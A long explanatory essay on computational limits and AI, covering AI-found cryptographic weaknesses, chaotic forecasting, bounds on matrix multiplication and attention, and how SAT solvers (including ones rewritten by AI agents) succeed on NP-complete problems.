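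Public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate privately without first sharing a secret, relies on mathematical problems that are only assumed to be hard. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might break these assumptions. By then AI had already weakened some less widely used designs. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

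A better growth rate can mean little for a key of fixed size, as a later finding shows. Several of the newer encryption standards rely on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that attacks certain structured lattices in n^O(log n) time, much less than researchers had thought necessary for large n. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest standard keys. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still impractical. The speedup grows with n, but the standards keep n at 256 and get extra security by adding more components.

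Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and it counts this as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. It also urged AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent.

Some older systems turned out to be weaker than people had assumed. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the problem lay in the underlying mathematics, so the weaknesses had always been there. They also said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. They planned to move their own systems to such standards by mid-2027. Because they withheld their methods, outsiders can't tell how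 much easier the attacks have become. Adams's suggestion that engineers could contain AI with barriers made from hard problems would rely on similar assumptions about how hard those problems are.

### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially, and missing information limits long-range forecasts more than computing time does. Suppose errors double every two days and a forecast becomes useless once its initial error has grown a thousandfold. The forecast is good for about 20 days. Doubling the accuracy of the instruments adds only two days, and a thousandfold improvement adds about 20. A faster computer similarly adds little to the size of problem a 2^n algorithm can solve, but in forecasting, a better algorithm can't help once it has used all the information in the measurements.

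Weather forecasts have improved a great deal because they were well short of this limit. The real atmosphere is harder to predict than the example, since errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones. Each improvement in the instruments therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, argued in 1969 that detailed forecasts would fail after a few weeks however good the measurements became.

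Forecasters can still change the question. They run a model many times from slightly different starting points to estimate the chance of rain, or they predict the average temperature of a season instead of the temperature on a given day. A seasonal average can help a farmer decide what to plant, but not a couple who want to know whether it will rain on their wedding in three months.

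## Do bounds on matrix multiplication and attention limit neural networks?

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying it by a table of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When a computer handles many lists at once, this becomes a product of two matrices. The operation has an exact definition, and since November 2026 theorists have known exactly how fast the number of steps it requires must grow as the matrices get larger. Language models also rely on attention, which compares every word of a text with every other word, but the known bounds on attention are only conditional, meaning that they depend on unproven assumptions.

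### Strassen's seven products

In this section, n is the number of rows in a square matrix. The schoolbook method of multiplying two such matrices takes n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries in the result is a sum of n products. The exponent ω (omega) is the smallest power for which n^ω operations are enough, up to an arbitrarily small margin in the exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that the schoolbook method shows ω is at most 3, and that ω is at least 2 because any method has to output n² entries.

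Researchers usually look for a saving on small matrices and then repeat it on larger ones, as Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) explains. Strassen found the first such saving in 1969. Cut each matrix into four square blocks, with A and B above C and D in the first matrix, and E and F above G and H in the second. The four blocks of the product are AE + BG, AF + BH, CE + DG and CF + DH, which take eight block multiplications. Strassen's method needs only seven:

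- P₁ = A(F − H)
- P₂ = (A + B)H
- P₃ = (C + D)E
- P₄ = D(G − E)
- P₅ = (A + D)(E + H)
- P₆ = (B − D)(G + H)
- P₇ = (A − C)(E + F)

The top right block is P₁ + P₂, which expands to AF − AH + AH + BH = AF + BH. The bottom left is P₃ + P₄, the top left is P₅ + P₄ − P₂ + P₆, and the bottom right is P₁ + P₅ − P₃ − P₇.

A program can apply the same trick recursively to each of the seven smaller products. Doubling n then multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, which gives a running time of n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807. The method uses 18 block additions where the schoolbook method uses 4, but the extra additions don't change the growth rate.

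Three levels of Strassen's algorithm reduce the number of multiplications to (7/8)³, or 67 percent, of the original. For n = 10,000, applying it recursively down to single entries would cut the multiplications about sixfold, but real programs stop much earlier. If additions and multiplications took the same time, one level would start to save time at about 15 rows, but on real chips the extra additions also require time to fetch and store data. *Strassen's Algorithm Reloaded on GPUs* (Huang, Yu and van de Geijn, 2020) compared a careful implementation with Nvidia's standard library on a graphics processor. One level was up to 11 percent faster, starting at 1,536 rows, and two levels were up to 19 percent faster, starting at 7,680. Strassen's subtractions also increase rounding errors, which is a drawback for neural networks that already use low-precision numbers.

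### Better schemes for small matrices

Applying Strassen's algorithm at two levels multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49 products. Google DeepMind has used AI to look for schemes with fewer. In 2022 its AlphaTensor system found one with 47, but that scheme works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In 2025 its AlphaEvolve system, which uses language models to write and revise programs and automated tests to score them, found a scheme with 48 products for matrices of complex numbers.

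Going from 49 products to 48 saves 2 percent each time a program cuts a matrix into sixteen blocks, and lowers the exponent from 2.807 to 2.792. The original scheme used complex numbers, and multiplying two of them takes at least three real multiplications, so it didn't help with the real numbers in neural networks. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic soon published a version with 48 products that avoids complex numbers. But a programmer can easily gain or lose more than 2 percent by arranging the data differently.

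### From 2.807 to 9/4

Theorists had already reached much lower exponents by other methods. Coppersmith and Winograd proved a bound of 2.3755 in 1990. Li (2026) notes in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* that later work along the same lines changed only the third decimal place. The latest of these improvements, in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026), lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. If the constant factors were equal, all the progress since 1990 would save about 4 percent of the steps at n = 10,000, and the 2026 improvement would save 0.15 percent.

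OpenAI then lowered the bound to 2.258 in late September and to 9/4, or 2.25, in early October. Its proof established the exponent without constructing an algorithm. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, supplied one. It begins with the task of multiplying one polynomial by several others. By combining the others beforehand and separating the results afterwards, a program can get c + 2 results, one of them partial, from only c multiplications. The combined polynomials are slightly longer, which uses up some of the saving. Repeating this in many variables leads to a method for matrices whose exponent can come as close as desired to

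1.5 × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 2, the formula gives an exponent of 3, the same as the schoolbook method. With c = 10 it gives 2.367, just below the record of August 2026, and as c grows it approaches 9/4. But the method needs many variables to get close to these values. With c = 10 and only ten variables, it produces 12^10, or about 62 billion, results at once.

Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its constant factors are enormous. If the constant factor were a trillion, the algorithm would take 10^12 · n^2.25 steps and beat n³ only for matrices with more than 10^16 rows. One such matrix has 10^32 entries, far more than all the computers in the world could store. Even for 3 × 3 matrices, nobody knew in 2024 the smallest number of multiplications needed.

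### A lower bound above n²

Many theorists expected ω to be 2. Aaronson often heard colleagues express extreme confidence in this, although he saw no strong argument for it. The best lower bounds had barely improved. For example, Markus Bläser's bound of 2.5n² multiplications improves only the constant factor (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

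OpenAI's proof of 24 November shows that ω is exactly 9/4. Maier describes it as a proof by contradiction. If some algorithm had an exponent below 9/4, one could use it repeatedly to shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate lower bound allows. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the formal version of the proof, and it passed two independent checking programs.

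The manuscript also gives a bound for each matrix size, which the formal version doesn't cover. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, no matter how many additions are used. The table compares this with the known exponents for n = 10,000, as if every algorithm had a constant factor of 1.

| Exponent | Source | Multiplications | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
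| 3 | Schoolbook method | 10^12 | none |
| 2.807 | Strassen | 1.7 × 10^11 | 6-fold |
| 2.792 | 48 products for 4 × 4 | 1.5 × 10^11 | 7-fold |
| 2.371 | Record in August 2026 | 3 × 10^9 | 330-fold |
| 2.25 | True value of ω | 10^9 | 1,000-fold |
| 2 | Former conjecture | 10^8 | 10,000-fold |

Even ω = 2 would have allowed at most about a 10,000-fold cut at this size, before constant factors. The manuscript's bound lowers that to 2,000-fold, since the product takes at least 500 million multiplications. Programmers have achieved almost none of this reduction. Two levels of Strassen's algorithm make the computation about 1.2 times as fast, and no known practical method comes close to the remaining factor. The bound on ω therefore limits a kind of improvement that has contributed very little to neural networks.

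### Faster code for the same multiplications

Leiserson and colleagues (2020) showed in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* how much faster a program can run without changing the schoolbook algorithm. They multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an 18-core computer, and every version of the program carried out the same 69 billion multiplications.

| Version | Running time in seconds | Speedup over Python |
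|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | 1 |
| Java | 2,373 | 11 |
| C | 543 | 47 |
| Loops run in parallel | 69.8 | 366 |
| Parallel divide and conquer | 3.80 | 6,727 |
| Vector instructions added | 1.10 | 23,224 |
| Hand-chosen vector instructions | 0.41 | 62,806 |

Java and C avoid most of the overhead of interpreting each Python instruction. Dividing the matrices into blocks keeps the data in fast memory, and vector instructions handle several numbers at a time. For comparison, the lower bound in OpenAI's manuscript implies that no exact algorithm could reduce the number of multiplications in this problem by more than a factor of 1,024.

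The Python version is a weak baseline, however, because nobody trains a large network with plain Python loops. Neural network libraries have long used code like the versions in the last few rows. The fastest version reached about 40 percent of the machine's theoretical peak, so better code for the same multiplications could run at most 2.5 times faster on that machine. This limit on constant-factor gains is much closer than the limit from complexity theory.

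AlphaEvolve's effect on training was of the same kind. DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide large matrix products into pieces. This made an important kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, 23 percent faster on average. Gemini's total training time fell by 1 percent as a result, so the kernel had probably taken about 5 percent of it. The improvement did not use the scheme of 48 products.

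### Fewer digits and fewer products

Neural networks tolerate rounding well, so developers have steadily reduced the precision of their arithmetic. Shorter numbers can be moved faster and multiplied with smaller circuits. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for most of the matrix products in training its V3 model, released in December 2024. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Nvidia, 2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained mostly in 4-bit arithmetic on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its results were close to those of an 8-bit version.

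Shortening the numbers also has a limit. Going from 32 bits to 4 halves their length three times, and only two more halvings are possible before each number is a single bit. The bound on ω doesn't apply to these savings, because it counts exact multiplications regardless of how long each one takes.

Programs can also skip multiplications. In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many small networks, and a selection step sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so it does about 18 times fewer multiplications than a network of the same size that uses all its parameters. The real gain is smaller, since the full network would probably perform better. Nvidia's chips support a milder form, in which two of every four weights are zero and the chip processes the rest at up to twice the usual rate. Both methods change the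 function the network computes, because they leave out some of the products.

### Bounds on moving data

Multiplication is often the fastest part of running a neural network. An H100 can carry out roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory, which it does at about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. When a language model writes a reply for a single user, it multiplies its weight matrices by one list of numbers at a time. With 16-bit weights, this takes about one operation per byte, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. Strassen's method can't help here, because the program uses each weight only once. Serving many users together can help, because the chip can then reuse each weight before fetching the next.

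In 1981 Jia-Wei Hong and H. T. Kung proved a lower bound on this traffic. If a chip's fast memory holds M numbers, a program that multiplies two n × n matrices with the schoolbook multiplications has to move at least a constant times n³/√M numbers in or out, whatever order it does them in.

A later proof divides the program's run into phases, each of which moves M numbers. During a phase, the program can use at most 2M entries from each matrix, because M could already be in fast memory and another M could pass in or out. The Loomis–Whitney inequality, a result in geometry, shows that 2M entries from each of the three matrices allow at most (2M)^1.5 of the multiplications. The program therefore needs at least n³/(2M)^1.5 phases, which together move about 0.35·n³/√M numbers.

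Programs can reach this growth rate by working on square blocks. Suppose n is 10,000 and fast memory holds 30,000 numbers, enough for one 100 × 100 block from each of the three matrices. The program can do a million multiplications with each pair of blocks it loads, which contains 20,000 numbers. It loads 20 billion numbers in total, compared with 2 trillion if it fetched both numbers for every multiplication. Because the bound is inversely proportional to √M, halving this traffic would take four times as much fast memory.

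### FlashAttention

These savings can matter a lot in attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of d numbers, called a query, a key and a value, where d is often 64 or 128. It scores each query against every key by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, so n tokens produce n² scores. For each query, every key gets a weight proportional to e^score, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

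Older programs wrote the whole table of scores to main memory and then read it back to compute the weights. FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, never stores the table. It loads keys and values into fast memory one block at a time, and for each query it keeps a running sum of e^score and a running sum of each value multiplied by its e^score. Dividing the second sum by the first at the end gives the exact weighted average, apart from rounding. To keep the numbers from getting too large, the program subtracts the highest score so far from each score and rescales both sums when it finds a higher one.

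An algorithm that does more arithmetic can still run faster. In a test on the language model GPT-2 with 1,024 tokens, Dao and colleagues found that FlashAttention did 13 percent more arithmetic than standard attention, because it recomputed some scores during training instead of storing them. But it moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3 and was nearly six times faster, taking 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

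In *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?*, Saha and Ye (2024) proved that no exact method can improve the growth rate of this traffic when fast memory holds at least d² numbers, as it does on current chips. The constant factor could still be reduced. In 2025 AlphaEvolve made one version of a FlashAttention kernel about 32 percent faster by revising code that a compiler had already optimised.

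### Quadratic bounds for attention

FlashAttention still computes all n² scores. Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) argued in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* that if SETH is true, no algorithm, even an approximate one, can avoid quadratic time in the worst case. This is because attention can solve the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to find a row from one list and a row from another that never have a 1 in the same position. The same problem links SAT to edit distance.

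One way to do this is to use the n rows in one list as queries and the n rows in the other as keys, scaled so that each clash (a position where both rows have a 1) lowers the score by 2·ln n. A clashing pair then has an e^score of at most 1/n², while a pair with no clash has an e^score of 1. An extra key of all zeros also has an e^score of 1. This key has the value 1, and all the others have the value 0.

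If a query clashes with every row in the other list, the e^score values of those n keys sum to at most 1/n, so nearly all the weight goes to the extra key and the output is close to 1. If the query has at least one partner with no clash, the extra key gets at most half the weight and the output is at most 0.5. A program can therefore tell whether a suitable pair exists by checking the n outputs. This test would still work if each output were off by 0.2, so the bound also covers approximate attention.

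Alman and Song (2023), in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, showed that the time needed to approximate attention depends on the size of the entries. They considered queries and keys whose length d is proportional to log n. If all the entries are much smaller than √(log n), an algorithm can approximate attention very accurately in nearly linear time. The scores then vary so little that a short polynomial can approximate e^score, and the algorithm never has to build the full table. Once the entries are about as large as √(log n), if SETH is true, no algorithm can do this in n^(2−ε) time for any fixed ε > 0.

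Trained networks can easily have scores in the difficult range. For a million tokens, 2·ln n is about 28, while the Chinese company Moonshot set a threshold of 100 for scores when it trained its Kimi K2 model in 2025. But the lower bounds describe the worst case, so large scores don't necessarily make a particular text hard.

### After the fall of SETH

The refutation of SETH removed the basis for these quadratic bounds. Alman and Song's fast algorithm for small entries still works because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. The reduction from orthogonal vectors also still holds, so attention is at least as hard as that problem. But the refutation doesn't provide a faster algorithm for either problem.

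A quadratic bound for attention can instead rest on the conjecture by Cygan and colleagues about SAT with clauses of any length, which also supports the bound for edit distance. If that conjecture is true, no algorithm computes attention in n^1.9 time, even with an extra factor of any fixed power of d. This is somewhat weaker than the earlier result. The proof of a bound for lists as short as log n uses a step that works only when clauses have a fixed length, which is the case that the new algorithms handle.

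*Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) proposes another replacement for SETH, a hypothesis about SAT formulas whose clause length grows with the logarithm of the number of variables. The hypothesis restores the quadratic bounds for edit distance and two other ways of comparing sequences. Bounds for attention might be recoverable similarly, but the hypothesis was proposed a few weeks after the previous one failed and has had little testing.

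These bounds matter less for short texts. GPT-3, from 2020, represents each token with 12,288 numbers and reads up to 2,048 tokens. At that length, comparing tokens accounts for only about 1.4 percent of its multiplications, if the program skips comparisons with later tokens. The rest come from multiplying by weight matrices, and they grow linearly with the length of the text. In a network of that width, comparisons would not make up half of the multiplications until the text reached about 150,000 tokens. Developers now want models to read whole books or large collections of code, so they have more reason to avoid the quadratic growth in comparisons.

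One approach keeps the quadratic growth but reduces the computation for most pairs of tokens. For each token, DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp model, released in September 2025, scores all earlier tokens with a small network and then applies full attention to only the 2,048 with the highest scores. For the last token in a 128,000-token text, this reduces the number of full-attention comparisons more than 60-fold. DeepSeek reported about the same quality as its previous model and cut its prices by more than half. The scoring still takes quadratic time, so the gain doesn't conflict with the bounds.

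### What linear-time alternatives lose

Linear attention replaces e^score with a simpler formula that transforms the query and the key separately and then multiplies the results. The program can then add each token's key and value to a single table and use that table for every later query. The table's size is fixed, so the total time grows linearly with the length of the text. Mamba and other state-space models use different update rules but also keep a fixed-size memory.

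These methods compute a different function from full attention, so they don't contradict the quadratic bounds. No transformation into lists of a fixed length can reproduce e^score exactly for every possible query and key. Their fixed memory also imposes a limit that doesn't depend on any conjecture. A table of 128 × 128 numbers with 16 bits each holds 262,144 bits, so it can't store every possible text longer than that. If tokens come at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, the table has room for about 16,000 of them. Full attention avoids this limit by keeping the key and value of every token, which takes more space than the table once the text exceeds 64 tokens.

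A large network has hundreds of such tables, and ordinary text is far from random, so the theoretical limit is high. In practice, models lose information well before they reach it. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia, 2024) found that Mamba models matched ordinary transformers (networks built on full attention) on many tasks but did worse at copying from their input, such as when looking up a number in a phone book.

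Many developers therefore build hybrids, in which a few layers use full attention and the rest use a linear method. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, trained 72 models with different mixtures. The share of full attention made little difference to how well the models predicted text in general, but their recall of details improved markedly as the mixture moved towards one full-attention layer for every three linear ones. An average score for text prediction can therefore hide the loss of recall expected from the linear layers' fixed memory.

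At that ratio, the loss can be hard to detect. Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* (2025) compared a three-to-one hybrid with a full-attention model trained the same way, and the hybrid scored higher overall on tests with short and long texts. It also needed up to 75 percent less memory for keys and values and generated text up to six times faster with a million tokens of input. Alibaba adopted the same ratio for its Qwen3-Next model in September 2025 and kept it for Qwen3.5 in February 2026.

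MiniMax, another Chinese developer, returned to full attention in every layer for its M2 model in October 2025. Its earlier models had used one layer of full attention for every seven linear ones. The company said these hybrids had looked as good as full attention on standard tests, and that it found clear weaknesses in multi-step reasoning only in larger models. MiniMax's hybrids used less full attention than Moonshot's or Alibaba's, which may explain part of the difference.

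## How do SAT solvers succeed on an NP-complete problem?

Many of the savings in neural networks come from computing something slightly different from the original function, but a SAT solver must determine correctly whether a formula has a solution. The rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* require main-event entrants to supply either the solution or a proof that none exists. No known algorithm is fast on every formula, yet engineers rely on SAT solvers to check circuits and software. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) note in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* that modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables and clauses.

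### Clause learning on a small formula

Suppose a host is choosing among five guests, subject to four rules:

1. Bob or Cara comes.
2. Cara stays away, or Dan comes.
3. Ann stays away, or Dan stays away, or Eve comes.
4. Ann stays away, or Dan stays away, or Eve stays away.

Each guest is a variable that is true if that person comes, each rule is a clause, and all four clauses must be true at once. A program could try all 32 guest lists, but most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL).

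The solver guesses that Ann comes, and then that Bob comes. Neither guess forces anything else. Next it guesses that Cara comes. Now clause 2 can be satisfied only if Dan comes, and then clause 3 only if Eve comes. Filling in forced values like these is called propagation. But clause 4 is now false, because Ann, Dan and Eve are all coming.

The solver then works out the cause of this conflict. Clause 3 allows both Ann and Dan to come only if Eve comes, and clause 4 allows it only if she doesn't. The two clauses together imply a new one, "Ann stays away, or Dan stays away", which the solver adds to the formula.

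Because Bob doesn't appear in this learned clause, the solver undoes its guesses about both Cara and Bob and jumps back to the point where only Ann had a value. The learned clause now forces Dan to stay away, clause 2 forces Cara to stay away, and clause 1 forces Bob to come. Every clause is then true, whether or not Eve comes.

An older method from 1962, called DPLL after its inventors' initials, would have gone back only to the guess about Cara. With fifty unrelated guesses between Ann and Cara, it might have run into the same clash between Ann and Dan in many of the 2^50 combinations of those guesses, whereas a CDCL solver records the clash once.

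The rule for combining clauses is called resolution. It takes two clauses, one containing a variable and the other containing its negation, removes that variable from both, and joins what remains. If a formula has no solution, the solver eventually derives an empty clause, which can't be true. The steps leading to it form a proof, called a refutation, that the formula has no solution.

### Better solvers with the same worst case

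*The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) traces the techniques that later solvers added to clause learning. The table lists some of the main ones.

| Solver | Addition | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Chaff, 2001 | Watched literals | Ignores most clauses during propagation |
| Chaff, 2001 | Branching scores | Guesses the variables that took part in recent conflicts |
| SatElite, 2005 | Simplification before the search | Removes variables and redundant clauses |
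| Rsat, 2007 | Rapid restarts | Often drops all guesses, but keeps the learned clauses and each variable's last value |
| PrecoSAT, 2009 | Simplification during the search | Keeps shrinking the formula as the solver learns more |
| Glucose, 2011 | Better clause deletion | Discards the learned clauses that seem least useful |
| CaDiCaL, 2019 | Local search | Looks for promising values by changing one variable at a time |

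Watched literals save time because a clause can't force a variable's value while at least two of its entries could still be true. The solver picks two such entries in each clause and checks the clause again only when one of them becomes false. It can therefore ignore a clause with a hundred entries for most of the search.

None of these additions improved the worst-case bound. Watched literals make each step faster, and branching scores and restarts are heuristics. For 3-SAT formulas of any realistic size, the best guarantee still comes from a different, randomised algorithm, and that guarantee has barely improved since 2011. The algorithm that refuted ETH in 2026 has a much better growth rate, but Szeider calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on any formula that fits in a computer.

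Clause learning lowers the growth rate of solving time on some families of formulas, not just the constant factor. On these families, DPLL takes exponential time however well it guesses, while a CDCL solver that makes good guesses takes only polynomial time. The worst case over all formulas remains exponential.

### Why industrial formulas are easier

A formula that describes a circuit has one variable for each input and one for each gate. If the circuit has 100 inputs and 10,000 gates, a brute-force search over the variables has 2^10,100 cases. But once the inputs have values, propagation determines the value of every gate, so there are only 2^100 cases to consider. That is still too many to try, but a conflict usually involves only a small part of the circuit, and one learned clause can rule out an enormous number of cases.

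Researchers have proposed several ways to measure this kind of structure.

| Measure | What it captures | As a guide to running time |
|---|---|---|
| Treewidth | How closely the links between variables resemble a tree | A small value guarantees fast solving, but solvers also do well on many formulas with large values |
| Backdoor size | How few variables need values before the rest become easy | A small backdoor makes a short search possible, but finding it can be hard |
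| Modularity | How far the variables form clusters with few links between them | Often better than the size of the formula, but some strongly clustered formulas are hard |
| Backbone size | How many variables have the same value in every solution | A weak guide |

Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman introduced backdoors in 2003. A backdoor is a group of variables that, once given the right values, lets a simple procedure find the rest of the solution. One of their examples, a planning formula with nearly 7,000 variables, had a backdoor of a dozen. There are only 4,096 ways to set a dozen variables, but a solver doesn't know in advance which dozen to choose.

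In 2014, Zack Newsham and colleagues reported that a statistical model using modularity explained about half of the variation in solving time. But in 2016, Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia proved that random formulas with strong clusters can still require exponentially long resolution proofs. In the broadest comparison, Edward Zulkoski and colleagues tested such measures in 2017 on nearly 7,000 industrial and handcrafted formulas. Each measure correlated only weakly with solving time, although some combinations correlated much more strongly.

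There is thus good evidence that structure makes industrial formulas easier, but no single number measures the effect. How much a new technique helps also depends on the kind of formula. *Rethinking Clause Management for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2026) describes a new way to choose which learned clauses to keep. The method improved the time score of Kissat, a leading solver, by about 40 percent on arithmetic circuits but by only 4.7 percent on the 2022 competition formulas.

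### Old solvers on new computers

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared progress in software and hardware by running old and new solvers on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 formulas.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
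| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers solved an average of 94 formulas on the old computer, compared with 80 for the old solvers on the new one. But each group solved 124 formulas in total, counting every formula that at least one of the group's three solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that software had contributed at least as much as hardware.

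The two kinds of progress also depend on each other. Old solvers on the old computer solved an average of 53 formulas. New hardware alone added 27 and new software alone added 41, but together they added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. Any split of the total gain between software and hardware is therefore partly arbitrary. One likely reason for the larger combined gain is that developers tune their programs to current machines. Of the three new solvers, MapleSat solved the most formulas on the new computer but the fewest on the old one.

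Fichte and colleagues also tested programs by Donald Knuth, who had implemented several methods in a uniform style. On the 2019 computer, his basic DPLL program solved 4 formulas and his CDCL program solved 98. Since the programmer and the machine were the same, this difference is good evidence that the method itself matters.

Biere and colleagues called the time leap experiment "bogus", partly because it didn't check the answers. For example, zChaff reported a solution to one formula within a tenth of a second, although the formula has none. Biere and colleagues found nine contradictory answers among the old solvers' results on the new hardware, and argued that correcting the errors would make the new solvers look much better. The choice of formulas may also understate software progress, since Fichte and colleagues avoided recent competition formulas that were too large for the old computer.

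### Thirty years of solvers on one machine

Biere and colleagues tested a claim by other SAT researchers that there had been no major breakthrough in nearly two decades. They repaired 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022, most of them competition winners, and ran them on the same 2016 hardware. Each solver had 5,000 seconds for each of 2,000 formulas from six competitions.

Newer solvers consistently solved more formulas. On the 2022 set, the ranking followed the release dates almost exactly. Performance jumped sharply when simplification arrived around 2005 and again between 2016 and 2020, the second time probably because of several techniques together. Jumps came every three to five years, with slow improvement in between.

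The researchers acknowledge that they all compete in or help organise the SAT Competition, so they have an interest in showing that it works. Developers also tune their solvers on past competition formulas, though this doesn't easily explain why the four best solvers on the 2002 formulas dated from 2019 to 2022. A more serious limitation is that progress in competitions may not carry over to other uses. Biere and colleagues cite a study in which competition winners from 2016 to 2020 were mostly no better than MiniSat, a solver from the 2000s, at solving a series of related formulas as part of an optimisation task.

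### Solvers improved by AI agents

In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), Yu, Liang and colleagues at Nvidia and the University of Maryland used AI agents to rewrite whole SAT solvers. The agents started with five solvers from the 2024 competition and revised the code for 70 rounds, testing it on that year's formulas. On the 2025 formulas, which the agents hadn't seen, the three best rewritten solvers solved 344 to 347. The top two competition entrants solved 334 and 331 on the same machines.

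That is an increase of about 4 percent over the 2025 winner. Yu and colleagues describe the winner as human-designed, but Green and colleagues report that its developers also used language models to improve it. The 2026 competition gave AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers their own categories and made them ineligible for the regular prizes.

Green and colleagues got much larger gains by giving up generality. They divided 31,809 formulas into 189 families by origin and had an agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, write a new solver for each family. The agent saw 80 percent of each family's formulas, and the researchers tested the solver on the rest. They compared it with the best of four recent competition winners for that family.

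The specialised solvers beat this choice in 64 percent of families. Their time scores were 5 times better on average, including the time to check the answers and counting each unsolved formula as twice the time limit. Each solver cost about $37 and took an hour and a half to produce. A separate program checks every answer, so nobody has to trust the agent's code.

The agents mostly combined known techniques rather than inventing new algorithms. In one family, the solver detected that the formula described rooks on a chessboard and proved that there were too many rooks for the rows. But such specialisation can be brittle. One solver was 10,000 times worse than the competition winner on its test set because the set included a formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses, and the agent had seen no such example in that family. The researchers also tried specialised solvers inside five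 real systems, but on new tasks these beat the existing tools in only two.

### A lower bound that binds

The rook example is a version of the pigeonhole problem, the impossible task of putting n pigeons into n − 1 holes with no two sharing. With 11 pigeons and 10 holes, the formula has 110 variables and 561 clauses. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the number of clauses resolution needs to refute these formulas grows exponentially with n. Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi later found a simpler proof that at least 2^(n/20) clauses are needed.

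Beame and Pitassi's argument considers only arrangements with every hole full, so "pigeon 3 is not in hole 5" means that some other pigeon is there. Every clause then becomes a list of pigeon-and-hole pairs, at least one of which must be true. A refutation starts with clauses that depend on at most one pigeon each and ends with a contradiction that depends on all n pigeons. Each resolution step combines two clauses into a new one that depends on at most as many pigeons as the two did in total. Some clause along the way must therefore depend on between one third and two thirds of the pigeons, and Beame and Pitassi showed that such a clause contains at least 2n²/9 pairs.

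Suppose that a refutation has fewer than 2^(n/20) long clauses, meaning those with at least n²/10 pairs. Some pair must appear in at least a tenth of them. Putting that pair's pigeon in its hole makes those clauses true, so they drop out, and the remaining clauses refute the problem with one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole. After about 0.329n such placements, no long clauses remain. But 0.671n pigeons are left, so the remaining refutation must contain a clause with at least 2(0.671n)²/9 pairs, which is slightly more than n²/10. This is a contradiction, so every refutation has at least 2^(n/20) long clauses.

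A basic CDCL solver is subject to this bound because its learned clauses form a resolution proof. With 2,000 pigeons, it would have to derive at least 2^100 clauses, or about 10^30, even with better guesses, faster restarts and faster propagation. In practice, such solvers already slow down badly with a dozen or so pigeons.

Other methods of reasoning avoid the problem:

- A solver that can count adds up the requirements. The n pigeons need n places and the holes provide only n − 1.
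- A solver that uses symmetry notices that the holes are interchangeable. It can put the first pigeon in the first hole without loss of generality, the second in the second, and so on until the last pigeon has nowhere to go. With 11 pigeons, this replaces 10! = 3,628,800 arrangements with one.
- Formulas about odd and even sums can also require exponentially long resolution proofs, but a solver can treat them as equations and eliminate variables in polynomial time. On one such family, Green and colleagues' specialised solver scored about 323,000 times better than the best general one.

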